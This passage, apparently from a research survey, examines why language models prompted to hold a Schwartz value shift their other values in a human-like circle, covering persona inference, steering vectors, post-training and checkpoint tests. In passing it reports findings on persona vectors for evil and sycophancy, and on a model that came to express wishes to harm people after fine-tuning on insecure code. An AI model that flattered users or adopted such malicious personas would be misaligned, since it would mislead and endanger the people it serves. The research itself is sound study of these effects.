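Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a model to an improviser rather than an actor who has studied a part. In their view, the model maintains a distribution over all the characters that fit the text so far and narrows it as the text continues, rather than choosing one character at the start. Their example is a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot agrees to think of an object but doesn't pick one. If the player gives up and asks for the answer, then has the chatbot regenerate its reply, it may name a different object that also fits everything it said before. Similarly, an anchored model need not settle on a particular ambitious person before it rates the first portrait.

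Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three researchers at the AI company Anthropic, give the current form of the account in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant that users talk to. They don't claim the idea is original, and they are unsure how much of a model's behaviour it explains. They are mainly concerned with the Assistant's character. Value anchor prompts are a simpler case in one way, because the prompt changes the persona without further training.

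### An example with three kinds of person

If k stands for a kind of person, the account says that

p(answer | anchor) = Σₖ p(k | anchor) p(answer | k)

The model's answer is a weighted average of the answers that different kinds of people would give. The anchor changes the weight of each kind of person, k. By Bayes' rule, the new weight p(k | anchor) is proportional to the old weight p(k) times p(anchor | k), the probability that the anchor's phrase would describe such a person. Averaging this way assumes that the anchor changes only the weights, not the answers each kind of person would give.

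The table gives invented numbers for the achievement anchor, "being ambitious and successful". The last four rows show the average rating, from 1 to 6, that each kind of person gives to a value.

| | Careerist | Carer | Adventurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before the anchor | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Probability that the phrase describes them | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Weight after the anchor | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
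| Achievement | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Power | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Benevolence | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Personal security | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The product for the careerist is 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15, and the other two products are 0.025 each. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.20, gives the weights after the anchor. The expected score for power rises from 3.0 (0.25 × 5 + 0.50 × 2 + 0.25 × 3) to 4.4, and benevolence falls from 5.0 to 3.6. Personal security, which is about a quarter of the way round the circle from achievement, hardly changes (3.75 to 3.88) because careerists and carers rate it equally.

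The drop in benevolence is in the raw scores, so centring didn't cause it. Such a drop is hard to explain by similarity of meaning, since ambition doesn't contradict kindness. If the model is inferring a kind of person, the drop happens because the anchor shifts weight from people who rate kindness very highly to people who don't.

Three kinds of person are enough to produce a circular map. Their weights add up to 1, so only two can vary freely between anchors, and every value's expected score depends on those two weights, as in the formula with u and v from the discussion of Gemma 2 9B. Apart from noise, each correlation is then the cosine of the angle between two directions in a plane. A model therefore wouldn't need a separate persona for each of the 19 values, though the values will be in the right order on the circle only if its personas rate them roughly as real people do. With only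 two kinds of person, every correlation would be 1 or −1, and the map would be a line.

The account also predicts consistent answers, because each answer the model gives is further evidence about who is speaking. Suppose every carer, 30% of adventurers and 5% of careerists would give a benevolence item a 6. Under the achievement anchor, the model gives a 6 with probability 0.20. If it does, the carer's weight rises from 0.125 to 0.625, and the expected score for power drops from 4.4 to 2.8. This fits Hyland's finding that GPT-4o-mini's answers to related items agreed when it saw the whole questionnaire but not when it saw each item separately.

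However, the poor maps under the basic prompt are a problem for this explanation too, because chance answers should also have shifted the weights. Supporters can reply that the basic prompt asks how much the portrait is "like you", which puts nearly all the weight on the Assistant, so chance answers can't shift it much. That is plausible, but nobody has measured the weights.

Unlike word matching, this explanation can account for prompts that don't mention values. A surname or an occupation is weak evidence about a person, but it might be enough for Gemma 2 9B. A generated character sketch is stronger evidence, which is consistent with the sketch doing about as well as the anchor in GPT-4. If the explanation is right, we should also expect some exaggeration. As Shanahan and colleagues point out, the characters in the training text come from novels and screenplays as well as biographies and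 interviews, and ambitious people in novels may well be more ruthless than ambitious people in surveys.

### Evidence from activations

If models infer personas, those personas should be detectable in their activations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues developed a method for detecting them, which they call persona vectors. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a description of a trait in ordinary language. The method uses that description to derive a direction in the same way that the value directions described earlier were derived.

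According to Marks and colleagues, Chen's group found such vectors for evil, for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for a tendency to make things up. Adding a vector to the activations produced the trait. Descriptions in the prompt, examples of the trait and additional training all changed how strongly the activations expressed it. So a description of a speaker can act through the same internal variable as training does. But the evidence concerns one trait at a time, and finding a vector for evil doesn't show that a prompt about ambition makes a model rate kindness lower, the effect the persona account has to explain.

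In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied whole characters instead. They asked three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 roles, including a consultant, a bard, a teenager and a ghost. For each role, the model answered the same 240 questions under five different prompts, giving 1,200 responses. Another model removed out-of-character responses. The researchers then averaged the activations over the words of the remaining responses to get a vector for each role.

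The researchers used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the role vectors differ most. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variance among roughly 400 role vectors. The main direction was very similar in all three models, and the roles' positions on it correlated above 0.92 between models. Bohemians, bards and ghosts were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other, close to the default Assistant. When the researchers pushed a model's activations slightly away from the Assistant, the model took on other roles more fully. A stronger push often made it sound mystical or theatrical.

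This supports the idea that models represent characters fairly compactly, which the account requires. It is less informative about values, because none of the main directions closely matches either dimension of Schwartz's circle. The closest is Qwen's third direction, which runs from caregivers and healers to hackers and saboteurs and slightly resembles the contrast between concern for others and self-interest. The role list included ghosts and hive minds, so it was unlikely to bring out the differences between ordinary people's priorities, and the missing dimensions are only weak evidence against the account.

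It is also unclear whether the role vectors reflect character or style, because they are averages over the words used in each role, and a bard and a reviewer use different words. An anchored model writes only numbers when it fills in the questionnaire, so researchers could check whether the vector for, say, an altruist is active while the model answers under a benevolence anchor.

To find out whether the directions come from pretraining, Lu and colleagues ran the post-trained Gemma model's responses through its base model and repeated the analysis. The main directions were nearly identical, so the base model evidently represents the differences between characters when it processes their words. Because it didn't write the responses, the test doesn't show that it would play the characters equally well.

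Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested the Bayesian part of the account. They gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of a persona answering yes or no to statements, then measured the probability that the model would answer a new statement in the same way. The five personas were a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. In some runs the researchers also steered the activations towards the persona. If c is the persona, c′ is any behaviour that doesn't match it, and x is the prompt, Bayes' rule in logarithmic form gives

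log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

Bigelow and colleagues proposed that examples increase the last term and steering changes the term before it, so the two effects add up. This explains why behaviour can change suddenly. If a persona starts with a probability of 1%, evidence that multiplies its odds by ten raises the probability to only 9%. Another factor of ten, from more examples or from steering, raises it to 50%, and a third factor of ten raises it to 91%. Their model predicted the language model's answers at steering strengths not used to fit it, with an average correlation of 0.98 over the five personas.

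The close fit is good evidence that prompts and steering combine in this way. It is weaker evidence that the model infers a persona, because the researchers treat the probability of a matching answer as the model's belief in the persona. A single tendency to give such answers, without any belief about a persona, could follow the same S-shaped curve. Their prompts also included examples of the persona's answers, while a value anchor prompt describes a person without giving answers. They didn't examine whether the examples changed the model's answers about anything else.

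### Naming a value without naming a person

In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) found that naming one of Schwartz's values did not steer models towards it, which seems to contradict Rozen's result.

The steering result comes from a side experiment in a study of consistency. Moore and colleagues compiled about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, from euthanasia to Thanksgiving, in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. They tested large open models, including Llama 2 and Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, as well as GPT-4o. They measured how much the answers changed when they reworded a question, translated it, asked a related one or let the model write freely. On their scale, 0 means identical answers and about 0.46 is the maximum for questions with two options. Across related questions on American topics, Llama 3 averaged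 0.19 and its base model 0.12, against 0.29 for human participants. The comparison makes people look less consistent because they could only choose an option, while the models' scores used probabilities. Still, the models in this study were not erratic in general, and an explanation of the steering result has to account for that.

For the steering test, the researchers used the 21-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire. The prompt asked how much the person in the description "is like you", added the sentence "Answer according to the value of self-direction" (or another value), and gave one portrait with two options, like me or not like me. If c′ is the answer the model prefers when the prompt names value v, the effect of v is

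p(c′ | v) − p(c′ | no value)

Moore and colleagues ranked the value that a portrait measures against all the others by this effect. The ranks run from 0, when every other value had a larger effect, to 11, when the relevant value had the largest. They should cluster near 11 if naming a value works. They did not, and the team concluded that unrelated values had more influence than relevant ones. In an appendix caption, they write more cautiously that no model was much more steerable than chance. GPT-4o and Llama 3 did slightly better in Chinese and German than in English.

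The measure partly explains the poor result, because even a model that follows the value circle would score badly on it. Suppose that without a named value, the model calls a creative person "like me" with a probability of 0.95. Naming self-direction can raise that probability by at most 0.05. If naming conformity raises the probability of "not like me" from 0.05 to 0.80, the effect is 0.75. Conformity then ranks well above self-direction, although Schwartz's theory predicts this opposition between the two values. Neighbouring values cause a similar problem, since in Rozen's sessions they scored almost as high as the anchored value.

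This probably doesn't explain the whole result. If three opposing values and one neighbour outranked the relevant value, its rank would still be 7, compared with 5.5 by chance. For portraits the model normally rejects, such as those about power, the relevant value could also raise the score a lot. So something else about the prompts or the questionnaire must have weakened the effect, and the two studies differ in many ways.

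| | Rozen and colleagues | Moore and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | answer as a person with the value | answer according to the value |
| Description of the value | a phrase of four to fourteen words | its name |
| Questionnaire | 57 items, 19 values | 21 items, older set of values |
| Presentation | all items together, or one after another | one item per prompt |
| Answers | six-point scale | two options, with probabilities |
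| Result of interest | correlations across sessions | rank of the relevant value's effect |

The models are an unlikely cause, since Moore's group tested Llama 3 70B, a close relative of Llama 3.1 70B, which was one of the best models in Rozen's study. Under the persona account, the wording of the instruction could matter. "Answer as a person that is ambitious" changes who "you" refers to in the questionnaire. "Answer according to the value of achievement" leaves the Assistant as the speaker and gives it two instructions that may conflict, to rate how closely it resembles the portrait and to apply a value. Word association explains this result less well, because the name of the value is in the prompt either way.

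Other studies suggest that mentioning a person matters but isn't always necessary. Hyland's hedonism prompt worked even though its traits were mostly irrelevant, so just naming a value can be enough when the prompt attributes it to a person. Abbo and Belpaeme's prompts named a value without mentioning a person who holds it, and they worked too. In Yehudai's yes-or-no test, naming a value without explaining it made the pattern less consistent, which suggests that the short description also contributed to Moore's result.

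Researchers could separate the two influences by testing all four combinations of person or no person with a bare name or a full phrase, keeping the rest of Rozen's design the same. If the persona account is right, a full phrase without a person should do clearly worse than a bare name with a person.

### Whether a persona is more than a bundle of associations

A sceptic can object that a "kind of person" is only a name for words that occur together. On this view, "careerist" is a label for the links in text between ambition and money, long hours and impatience, and calling it a person adds nothing. Shanahan and colleagues wouldn't necessarily disagree, since they use role-play to describe behaviour and take no position on whether the model explicitly represents characters. Chen's results are also compatible with the objection, since Marks and colleagues report that the vector for evil breaks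 down into narrower features for manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories.

The formula can't settle this, because it can fit any data if the number of personas is unlimited. One could invent a separate persona for each anchor and define its answers as whatever the model gives under that anchor. The sum would then always match the model's answers without explaining them. The account is informative only if a fairly small number of personas covers many different prompts, and if the anchor affects the answers only by changing the personas' weights.

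The second condition predicts that the achievement anchor should add little when the prompt already makes the kind of person clear. Suppose a prompt begins with a detailed biography of a careerist that shows how she spends her time and treats her colleagues but never uses the anchor's words. The biography puts the weights at 0.96 for the careerist and 0.02 for each of the others, so the expected score for power is 4.90. Adding the anchor then raises the score by only 0.09, to 4.99, compared with 1.4 points without the biography. If the anchor worked through its own associations with power, it should push the score noticeably closer to 6 even after the biography.

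Associations might also saturate, so a useful test would keep the phrase but change whom it describes. The prompt could ask the model to answer as a nurse whose brother is ambitious and successful. If the model relies on a bundle of associations, the phrase would still raise the nurse's score for power somewhat. Under the persona account, her score should stay close to that of a nurse whose prompt mentions no brother, because the phrase gives little information about her.

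Two existing results favour the persona side. First, GPT-4o-mini lowered its power scores for an individual who does not value power, even though the prompt contained the word "power". Second, Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which a model was further trained to write insecure code for users who hadn't asked for it, and began to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. This didn't happen when the users in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code, even though the code was essentially the same. Writing insecure code suggests a malicious programmer only if nobody asked for it. A sceptic could still attribute the result to associations with the whole exchange rather than with the code, but associations that depend on who is doing what, and why, are hard to distinguish from a model of a person.

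Song's results for demographic prompts are evidence against this account. The questionnaire answers shifted much as real groups differ, but the preferences among replies did not. If the prompt had selected a kind of person, both should have shifted that way, although the style of the replies may explain part of the difference. Marks and colleagues attribute some un-humanlike behaviour to a model's limited ability to play its persona. One could argue the same here, but that makes the account harder to refute unless its supporters specify in advance which answers a persona should change.

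## Instruction and preference training

The persona account assumes that a model learns its characters in pretraining. But a value anchor prompt is an instruction, and models learn to follow instructions in post-training, so the human-like pattern might come from that stage instead.

Post-training usually has two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies to instructions. In preference optimisation, it learns to favour the kind of reply that people, or another model, chose over an alternative. Some of the example dialogues ask the assistant to play a part, such as a miser, and a good reply stays in character. Someone comparing two of the miser's replies will probably reject one in which he gives his savings to strangers. After many such comparisons, the model could have learnt that a person who loves money should score low on generosity, which is on the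 opposite side of the value circle from wealth.

Preference training also rewards socially approved answers, which would help explain why tolerance ranks so high and power so low in the default profile. Under the basic prompt, GPT-4's answers rank conformity to rules first, as one might expect of an assistant trained to follow rules.

Approval can't explain the circle, though, because the default profile doesn't affect the correlations. An anchor could change how approved the answers are, for instance if naming power made the model play a bad person and naming kindness made it play a good one. Self-enhancement and self-transcendence would then move in opposite directions, but every value would vary along a single dimension from bad to good, so the map would be a line. The circle also requires the contrast between openness and conservation, and neither is clearly more approved.

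Obedience isn't a sufficient explanation either, because a model that did only what the prompt asked would raise the named value and leave the others alone, which produces no circle. Tuned models sometimes come close to this. In their study of 106 models, Zhang, Chen and colleagues used a prompt to raise Qwen2.5-7B's score for power from 0.44 to 0.85, and its other scores stayed near their starting point. The prompt aimed at a target score, so the model may have treated it as a narrow order. In Rozen's experiment, the effect spread to values that the prompt didn't mention. If post-training caused this, some part of it must have taught the model which other values to change, and role-play dialogues are the best candidate.

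Rozen and colleagues raise this possibility but don't test it. They suggest that the pattern may emerge in pretraining, list fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (a form of preference optimisation) as alternatives, and recommend comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. Like the Llama models, GPT-4-0314 and Gemini 1.0 Pro had been through post-training, but the researchers don't specify which versions of Gemma 2 they used. The Gemma models were probably tuned too, because they returned usable lists of scores in all but one condition, and base models rarely do that. The experiment therefore probably included no base model.

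### Creating links and acting on them

Post-training could produce the effect in two ways. It could create the links between values, in which case a base model would not tend to rate wealth low for someone who loves nature. Or the base model could already have the links, and post-training could make it act on them when a prompt names a value. In the formula for the fall-off curve, creating the links would change the angles θᵢ, which place the values on the circle. Making the model act on them more would raise A, the strength of the anchor, or reduce the noise s².

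The value map does not distinguish the two well. Suppose a base model has all the right angles, but A is only 0.3 and s² is 1. Neighbouring values then correlate at 0.04 and the most distant ones at −0.04. With 300 sessions, chance typically moves a correlation by about 0.06, so the map would look almost random. If post-training raised A to 1.5 and cut s² to 0.5, as in the earlier example, a clear ring would appear. A researcher who compared only the maps would conclude that post-training had created the circle, even though the angles had not changed.

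The fall-off curve is more sensitive because it averages scores instead of correlating them. In the same weak base model, the wave would be easy to see, because the curve would fall by about 0.6 from top to bottom, while the average at each position would have a standard error of about 0.06.

Both kinds of change may occur within one behaviour. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined why Llama 3.1 8B agrees with a wrong answer in its prompt. The study measured the effect of individual attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, in the base model and the tuned one. In the late layers, the ten strongest heads had an average effect of about 0.12 in both models. In the early layers, post-training more than doubled the effect of the ten heads that were strongest after tuning, from 0.051 to 0.116. The result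 shows that a behaviour can become much stronger in post-training without being new, though agreeing with a false statement isn't the same as playing a person with certain values.

### How values change during post-training

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of values during post-training. The researchers started with four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3, and asked them 550 questions at many points during training. The questions covered 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. GPT-4o classified each reply as supporting, neutral or opposed, and its classifications matched the researchers' own for 92% of a sample of 100 replies.

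Supervised fine-tuning on two datasets, neither made to teach values, changed the answers quickly and in different directions. WildChat consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, and 72% of its relevant replies are neutral. Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on it raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and this change was essentially complete after 9% of the training steps. Alpaca is a synthetic set of tasks and answers, and 67% of its relevant replies are supportive. Training the same model on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01, but raised the probability of an answer supporting immigration by 0.15.

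Bhatia and colleagues then applied three methods of preference optimisation. PPO trains a separate model to score replies and penalises the language model for moving far from its fine-tuned version. DPO learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected replies and also uses the fine-tuned version as a reference. SimPO uses no reference and stops increasing the preferred reply's lead once it reaches a set margin. The table shows how much each method changed the probability of a supportive answer when the training data came from UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset.

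| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

The paper concludes that preference optimisation causes "minimal to no" drift. This is a little too strong, since a change of 0.27 is not far below the largest quoted for fine-tuning. But most of the changes are small, and the paper explains why well. In standard preference data, the preferred and rejected replies differ mostly in length, tone or style, and rarely in the values they express.

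To test the explanation, the researchers generated supporting and opposing replies to 9,453 prompts and trained models to prefer one side. When they rewarded support for immigration, DPO raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15, while PPO left it unchanged. Rewarding opposition with DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposing immigration. Preference optimisation can therefore change values, but how much depends on the data, the method and the model's starting position.

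These results concern a model's answers when it isn't asked to play a role. They suggest that much of the default profile comes from fine-tuning data, but they don't show whether naming nature as a value would lower the model's rating of wealth more after training than before it. They also make preference data a less likely source of the links between values. If the two replies in a pair express nearly the same values, training a model to prefer one teaches it little about which values go together. However, the replies might still differ in how well they stay in character, which the study didn't measure, and companies with commercial models may use preference data with sharper contrasts.

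When a model's answers shift within the first tenth of fine-tuning, the speed suggests that it may be selecting from positions it could already express, as Marks and colleagues' account of post-training would predict. But adopting a neutral tone is easier than learning how 19 values relate, so a model might not learn those relations as quickly.

### Base and tuned models compared

Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of Bloom-7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B without value anchors. In all three pairs, tuning made the answers less varied and moved their centre. Tuning moved earlier Llama models in a direction well away from the human average, and Llama 3.1 less so, but it moved Qwen models almost straight towards that average. This helps explain why tuned models give nearly the same answers every time under the basic prompt. It also means a base model may naturally vary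 more between sessions, which could make comparing maps without anchors misleading.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) made a comparison closer to the anchor experiment in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*. They wrote 36 scenarios in which two opposing Schwartz values conflict. One scenario, about a government plan for mass surveillance, sets security against self-direction. In some versions, the prompt asked the model to argue as someone on one side, such as a security official or a civil-rights activist. GPT-4o then rated how strongly each reply expressed each of the two values.

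Ten tuned models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, were tested with roles for and against each of ten values. In 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value, a role in favour of the value raised its score and a role against it lowered the score. An appendix reports the same test on Qwen2.5-32B before and after instruction tuning. The base model also expressed each value most when its role favoured that value and least when its role opposed it. This base model could therefore already adopt a point of view on request, which contradicts any post-training account in which role-playing begins with tuning.

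The result is less informative about links between values, because the scenario states the conflict and a value anchor prompt does not. A model can play a civil-rights activist in a story about surveillance without having learned that people who value freedom usually care less about security, since the story already makes security the other side's argument.

Two further tests in the same appendix suggest that tuning does more than amplify the base model's priorities. In one, the prompt invited criticism of a value. On a scale from −2 (rejection) to +2 (endorsement), the base model rated power at −0.67 and universalism at +0.15. After tuning, the scores were −1.35 and +0.58. The gap more than doubled, which looks like amplification. In the other test, the prompt demanded an urgent, binding decision, and several priorities changed direction.

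| Value | Change under pressure, base model | Change under pressure, tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Power | +2.97 | +0.77 |
| Stimulation | +0.39 | −0.49 |
| Hedonism | +0.30 | −0.96 |
| Conformity | −1.34 | +0.40 |
| Universalism | −1.87 | +0.07 |

The base model's changes resemble Schwartz's circle of values, with power rising as universalism falls and stimulation rising as conformity falls. However, each scenario forces a choice between two opposing values, so a gain for one tends to be a loss for the other whatever the model has learnt. Judging by the difference between the two columns, tuning changed which side the model takes by default in an emergency. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues describe the comparison as preliminary because it covers only one pair of models.

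*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) tested seven model families on 141 differences in how groups of people answer questions. It checked whether models playing members of those groups differ in the same direction. Base models got between 53.5% and 69.9% of the differences right, and four of the seven did better than chance. Post-training changed accuracy by a statistically clear amount only for Llama 3.1, which gained 16 points. The other six changes ranged from −3.5 to +7.4 points. Tülu, one of those six, starts from the same base model as Llama 3.1 but has different post-training, so the gain seems to depend on the training recipe.

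Some of Rozen and colleagues' best anchor results also came from Llama 3.1 models. If post-training helped these models answer as members of demographic groups, it may also have strengthened the anchor's effect. But in the demographic study, no model came near the 95% agreement between two halves of the human sample, and the prompts named groups rather than values.

Moore's comparison of Llama 3 with its base model showed that tuning doesn't always make answers more coherent, and Lu found that a base model already represents the differences between characters. The evidence so far fits the view that pretraining supplies most of what a model needs to play a person, while post-training sets the default profile and makes the model follow the instruction more reliably. None of these studies measured a fall-off curve in a base model, so they don't show whether the links between values exist before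 post-training.

### A checkpoint test

A direct test would measure the curve at many points in one model's training history. OLMo is suitable because its developers publish the training data and checkpoints from pretraining and the separate steps of post-training. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of how models respond to different varieties of a language, used base versions of OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and OLMo 3.1 with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, so researchers could also test whether size matters. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, has many pretraining checkpoints but no official assistant version. Its training text has the advantage of predating ChatGPT, since newer base models may have been pretrained on chatbot transcripts and collections of instructions. But Pythia is a weaker model, so a failure would be harder to interpret.

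Base models continue text, so the prompt should be the beginning of a document. It could read: "Below are the answers of a woman who cares most about obeying all rules and laws." One questionnaire item would follow, then the meaning of the six ratings and the words "Her rating:". Instead of having the model write an answer, the researchers would read off the probability p(k) of each rating k and calculate the expected score

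E = Σ k p(k) / Σ p(k)

where both sums run from 1 to 6. This removes chance from the scores and works even if the model's most likely continuation isn't a number. With 19 anchors and 57 items, each checkpoint needs 1,083 prompts. Asking every item separately also prevents earlier answers from influencing later ones, and a second run with all items together would show how much consistent answering adds.

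Let cₖ be the average score of the values k steps from the anchored one, with k from 0 to 18. The height of the wave is

A = (2/19) Σ cₖ cos(2πk/19)

and the share of the curve's variation that a cosine explains is

R² = (19/2) A² / Σ (cₖ − c̄)²

where c̄ is the average of the cₖ. R² is 1 for a perfect cosine. It is 0.57 for the plateau described earlier, in which an anchor raises five neighbouring values equally, and 0.11 if the anchor raises only the named value. A and R² therefore separate the two possibilities. If post-training only makes the model act on existing links, A should rise while R² stays high. If it creates the links, R² should start low and rise during fine-tuning or preference optimisation.

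The other explanations also make predictions about when the curve should appear.

| Explanation | Curve before post-training | Change during post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Shared wording | Narrow peak around the anchor, which shrinks when the items use different words | Peak may grow but stays narrow |
| Associations in ordinary text | Wave that grows gradually over pretraining | Height may rise, shape stays similar |
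| Memorised theory | Wave that appears once the model can state which values are neighbours | Height may rise, shape stays similar |
| Inferred kind of person | Wave that is stronger when the prompt attributes the value to a person | Height rises as the model follows role instructions better |
| Links from post-training | Peak at the named value only, or no peak | Wave appears |

The test best separates the last row from the three above it. It separates those three from each other less well, because they all predict a wave in the base model. The timing of memorised theory is also only a rough guide, since a model may learn to recite a theory and to understand people in the same period.

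The main difficulty is that base models follow questionnaire formats poorly, so a flat curve could mean either that the model has no links between values or that it can't follow the format. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports this problem with the small model Qwen3-1.7B. The base version produced gibberish when the prompt contained chat markers, so it was given plain text while the tuned version kept the chat format. The word "experience" then appeared in 15% of the base model's replies to introspective questions and 35% of the tuned model's. The paper acknowledges that part of such a difference may come from the format, and suggests showing the base model a few examples of the expected format instead.

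The examples for the value questionnaire could be completed items about tea or the weather that use all six ratings. They shouldn't reveal anything about the respondent's values, or they would act as a second anchor. Every checkpoint should receive the same plain-text prompts. The tuned checkpoints should also receive them in their usual chat format, because plain text may put them at a disadvantage.

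If a checkpoint doesn't raise the score of the anchored value, it isn't using the description or the rating scale, so its flat curve is no evidence about the links between values. If it raises the anchored value's score but not the neighbours' scores, missing links become a much more plausible explanation. Researchers could also avoid numerical ratings by having the model continue "She cares most about protecting nature. To her, being rich is" and comparing the probabilities of "important" and "unimportant".

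A stronger control would teach the base model the format without teaching it anything about values or role-play. Brief fine-tuning on questionnaires about food and the weather might be enough. Bhatia's results suggest that even ordinary tasks can shift a model's values, but a shift that is the same under every anchor changes only the default profile and cancels out of the curve. If a full wave appeared after this training, the links must have come from pretraining. If it didn't, the researchers could fine-tune two more copies on OLMo's public dialogues, one with the role-play examples and one without. A wave in only the first copy would be the best evidence yet that models learn the links by playing characters in post-training.

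## Value directions and neurons found inside models

If a model has learned, at any stage of training, that people who love nature seldom care about wealth, its parameters must encode that link, and researchers can look for it there. One way to start is to compare the model's internal activity when a prompt names a value with its activity when it expresses the same value unprompted. For example, a chatbot expresses benevolence when it advises someone to forgive a friend. If a value anchor prompt activates the same mechanisms as such advice, an explanation of the anchor's effect also has to fit how models handle values in ordinary conversation. If it activates separate mechanisms that respond mostly to the prompt's wording, the shared-wording explanation becomes more plausible.

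*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* makes this comparison in post-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. It finds substantial overlap, but also parts that only one of the two kinds of expression uses.

### Two directions for each value

The researchers took 26,334 opening messages from real chatbot conversations, chosen for their relevance to Schwartz's values, and had the model reply under two conditions. In one, it received no instruction about values. In the other, it received a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that defined one of the ten original values and told it to prioritise that value. They varied the prompt by combining five templates with 100 versions of the definition. One template begins "Answer the following question as if you considered yourself as prioritizing", which is close to a value anchor prompt.

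GPT-4o-mini then judged which replies expressed the value. Within each condition, its judgements give a set E of replies that express the value and a set U of replies that don't. If ā(r) is the average activation at one layer over all the tokens of reply r, the value direction is

v = (1/|E|) Σ ā(r) − (1/|U|) Σ ā(r)

where the first sum runs over E and the second over U. Each value therefore gets an unprompted direction vᵤ and a prompted direction vₚ.

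In Qwen2.5-7B, the two directions for the same value have a positive cosine similarity. The model's activations have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so the overlap is unlikely to be due to chance.

The researchers also trained linear classifiers to separate the two sets of replies. The classifiers were very accurate, with an F1 score of about 0.95, but their directions were less effective for steering than the difference between averages. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding the classifier's direction raised questionnaire scores by 1.72 points without a value prompt and 1.87 with one, while adding the difference between averages raised them by 2.41 and 2.84. A direction can therefore be accurate for recognising a value without being the one that most affects the model's answers.

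### Steering with and without the overlap

To test the two directions separately, the researchers removed from each the part that points along the other. For the unprompted direction, this leaves

vᵤ − (vᵤ · vₚ / vₚ · vₚ) vₚ

which is perpendicular to the prompted direction. They then multiplied each direction by 4 and added it to the activations at every token while Qwen2.5-7B filled in the Portrait Values Questionnaire. In a second test, the model answered the items in its own words and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 10. The table shows how much a value's score changed on average when the researchers steered towards that value. The five languages are English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean.

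| Direction added | Questionnaire, English | Questionnaire, five languages | Own words, five languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | +1.86 | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.44 | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Unprompted, overlap removed | +0.23 | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.31 | +1.62 | +0.52 |

Matching words between a prompt and an item can't have caused the change in the top row. No prompt named a value, either when the researchers extracted the unprompted direction or when they steered with it, yet steering with it raised the model's ratings of portraits of that value by almost two points on a six-point scale. The ratings must depend on something internal that is also active when the model gives ordinary advice.

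Removing the overlap between the two directions eliminates most of the unprompted direction's effect on the English questionnaire, but the prompted direction keeps more than half of its effect. It does so even though the removal shortened it by 32% to 73%, so the same multiplier gave a weaker push. A prompt therefore seems to add something that unprompted expression lacks. But when the model answers in its own words, what remains of the two directions has nearly the same effect (0.48 and 0.52). What the prompt adds matters mostly when the model has to choose a rating, which is all the model does in the anchor experiment.

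The questionnaire gains are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers used the same questionnaire to find the best layer for steering. They set the steering strength by raising it until the model began to lose more than a few points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Both directions also worked on a separate set of 2,973 dilemmas, so the effect isn't limited to that questionnaire.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the effects on the English questionnaire had the same order at a multiplier of 2, with increases of 1.22 and 1.73 for the full directions and 0.26 and 1.10 without the overlap. At a multiplier of 4, the full prompted direction raised English scores by only 1.02 and lowered Chinese scores by 1.71, while the prompted direction without the overlap raised English scores by 1.75 and Chinese scores by 1.39. The full direction had evidently become strong enough to disrupt the answers, so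 comparing two directions at a single strength can be misleading.

The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B are weak. At a multiplier of 2, the unprompted direction raised English questionnaire scores by 0.80 and the prompted one by 0.65, but in Korean they lowered the scores by 1.61 and 1.59. At a multiplier of 4, the prompted direction lowered even the English scores, by 0.30. The best layers for steering ranged from layer 0 for unprompted conformity to layer 27 for prompted self-direction, whereas in Qwen2.5-7B they were all between 8 and 15. The small model may have no stable value directions, or it may answer questionnaires too erratically for the search to find them. One therefore can't assume that such directions exist in every language model. These results don't conflict with the anchor experiment, because its smallest model had 8 billion parameters.

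### The circle among the shared axes

To describe what the two directions have in common, the researchers used singular value decomposition. They put the directions side by side as the columns of a matrix V and wrote it as

V = [vᵤ, vₚ] = U Σ Rᵀ

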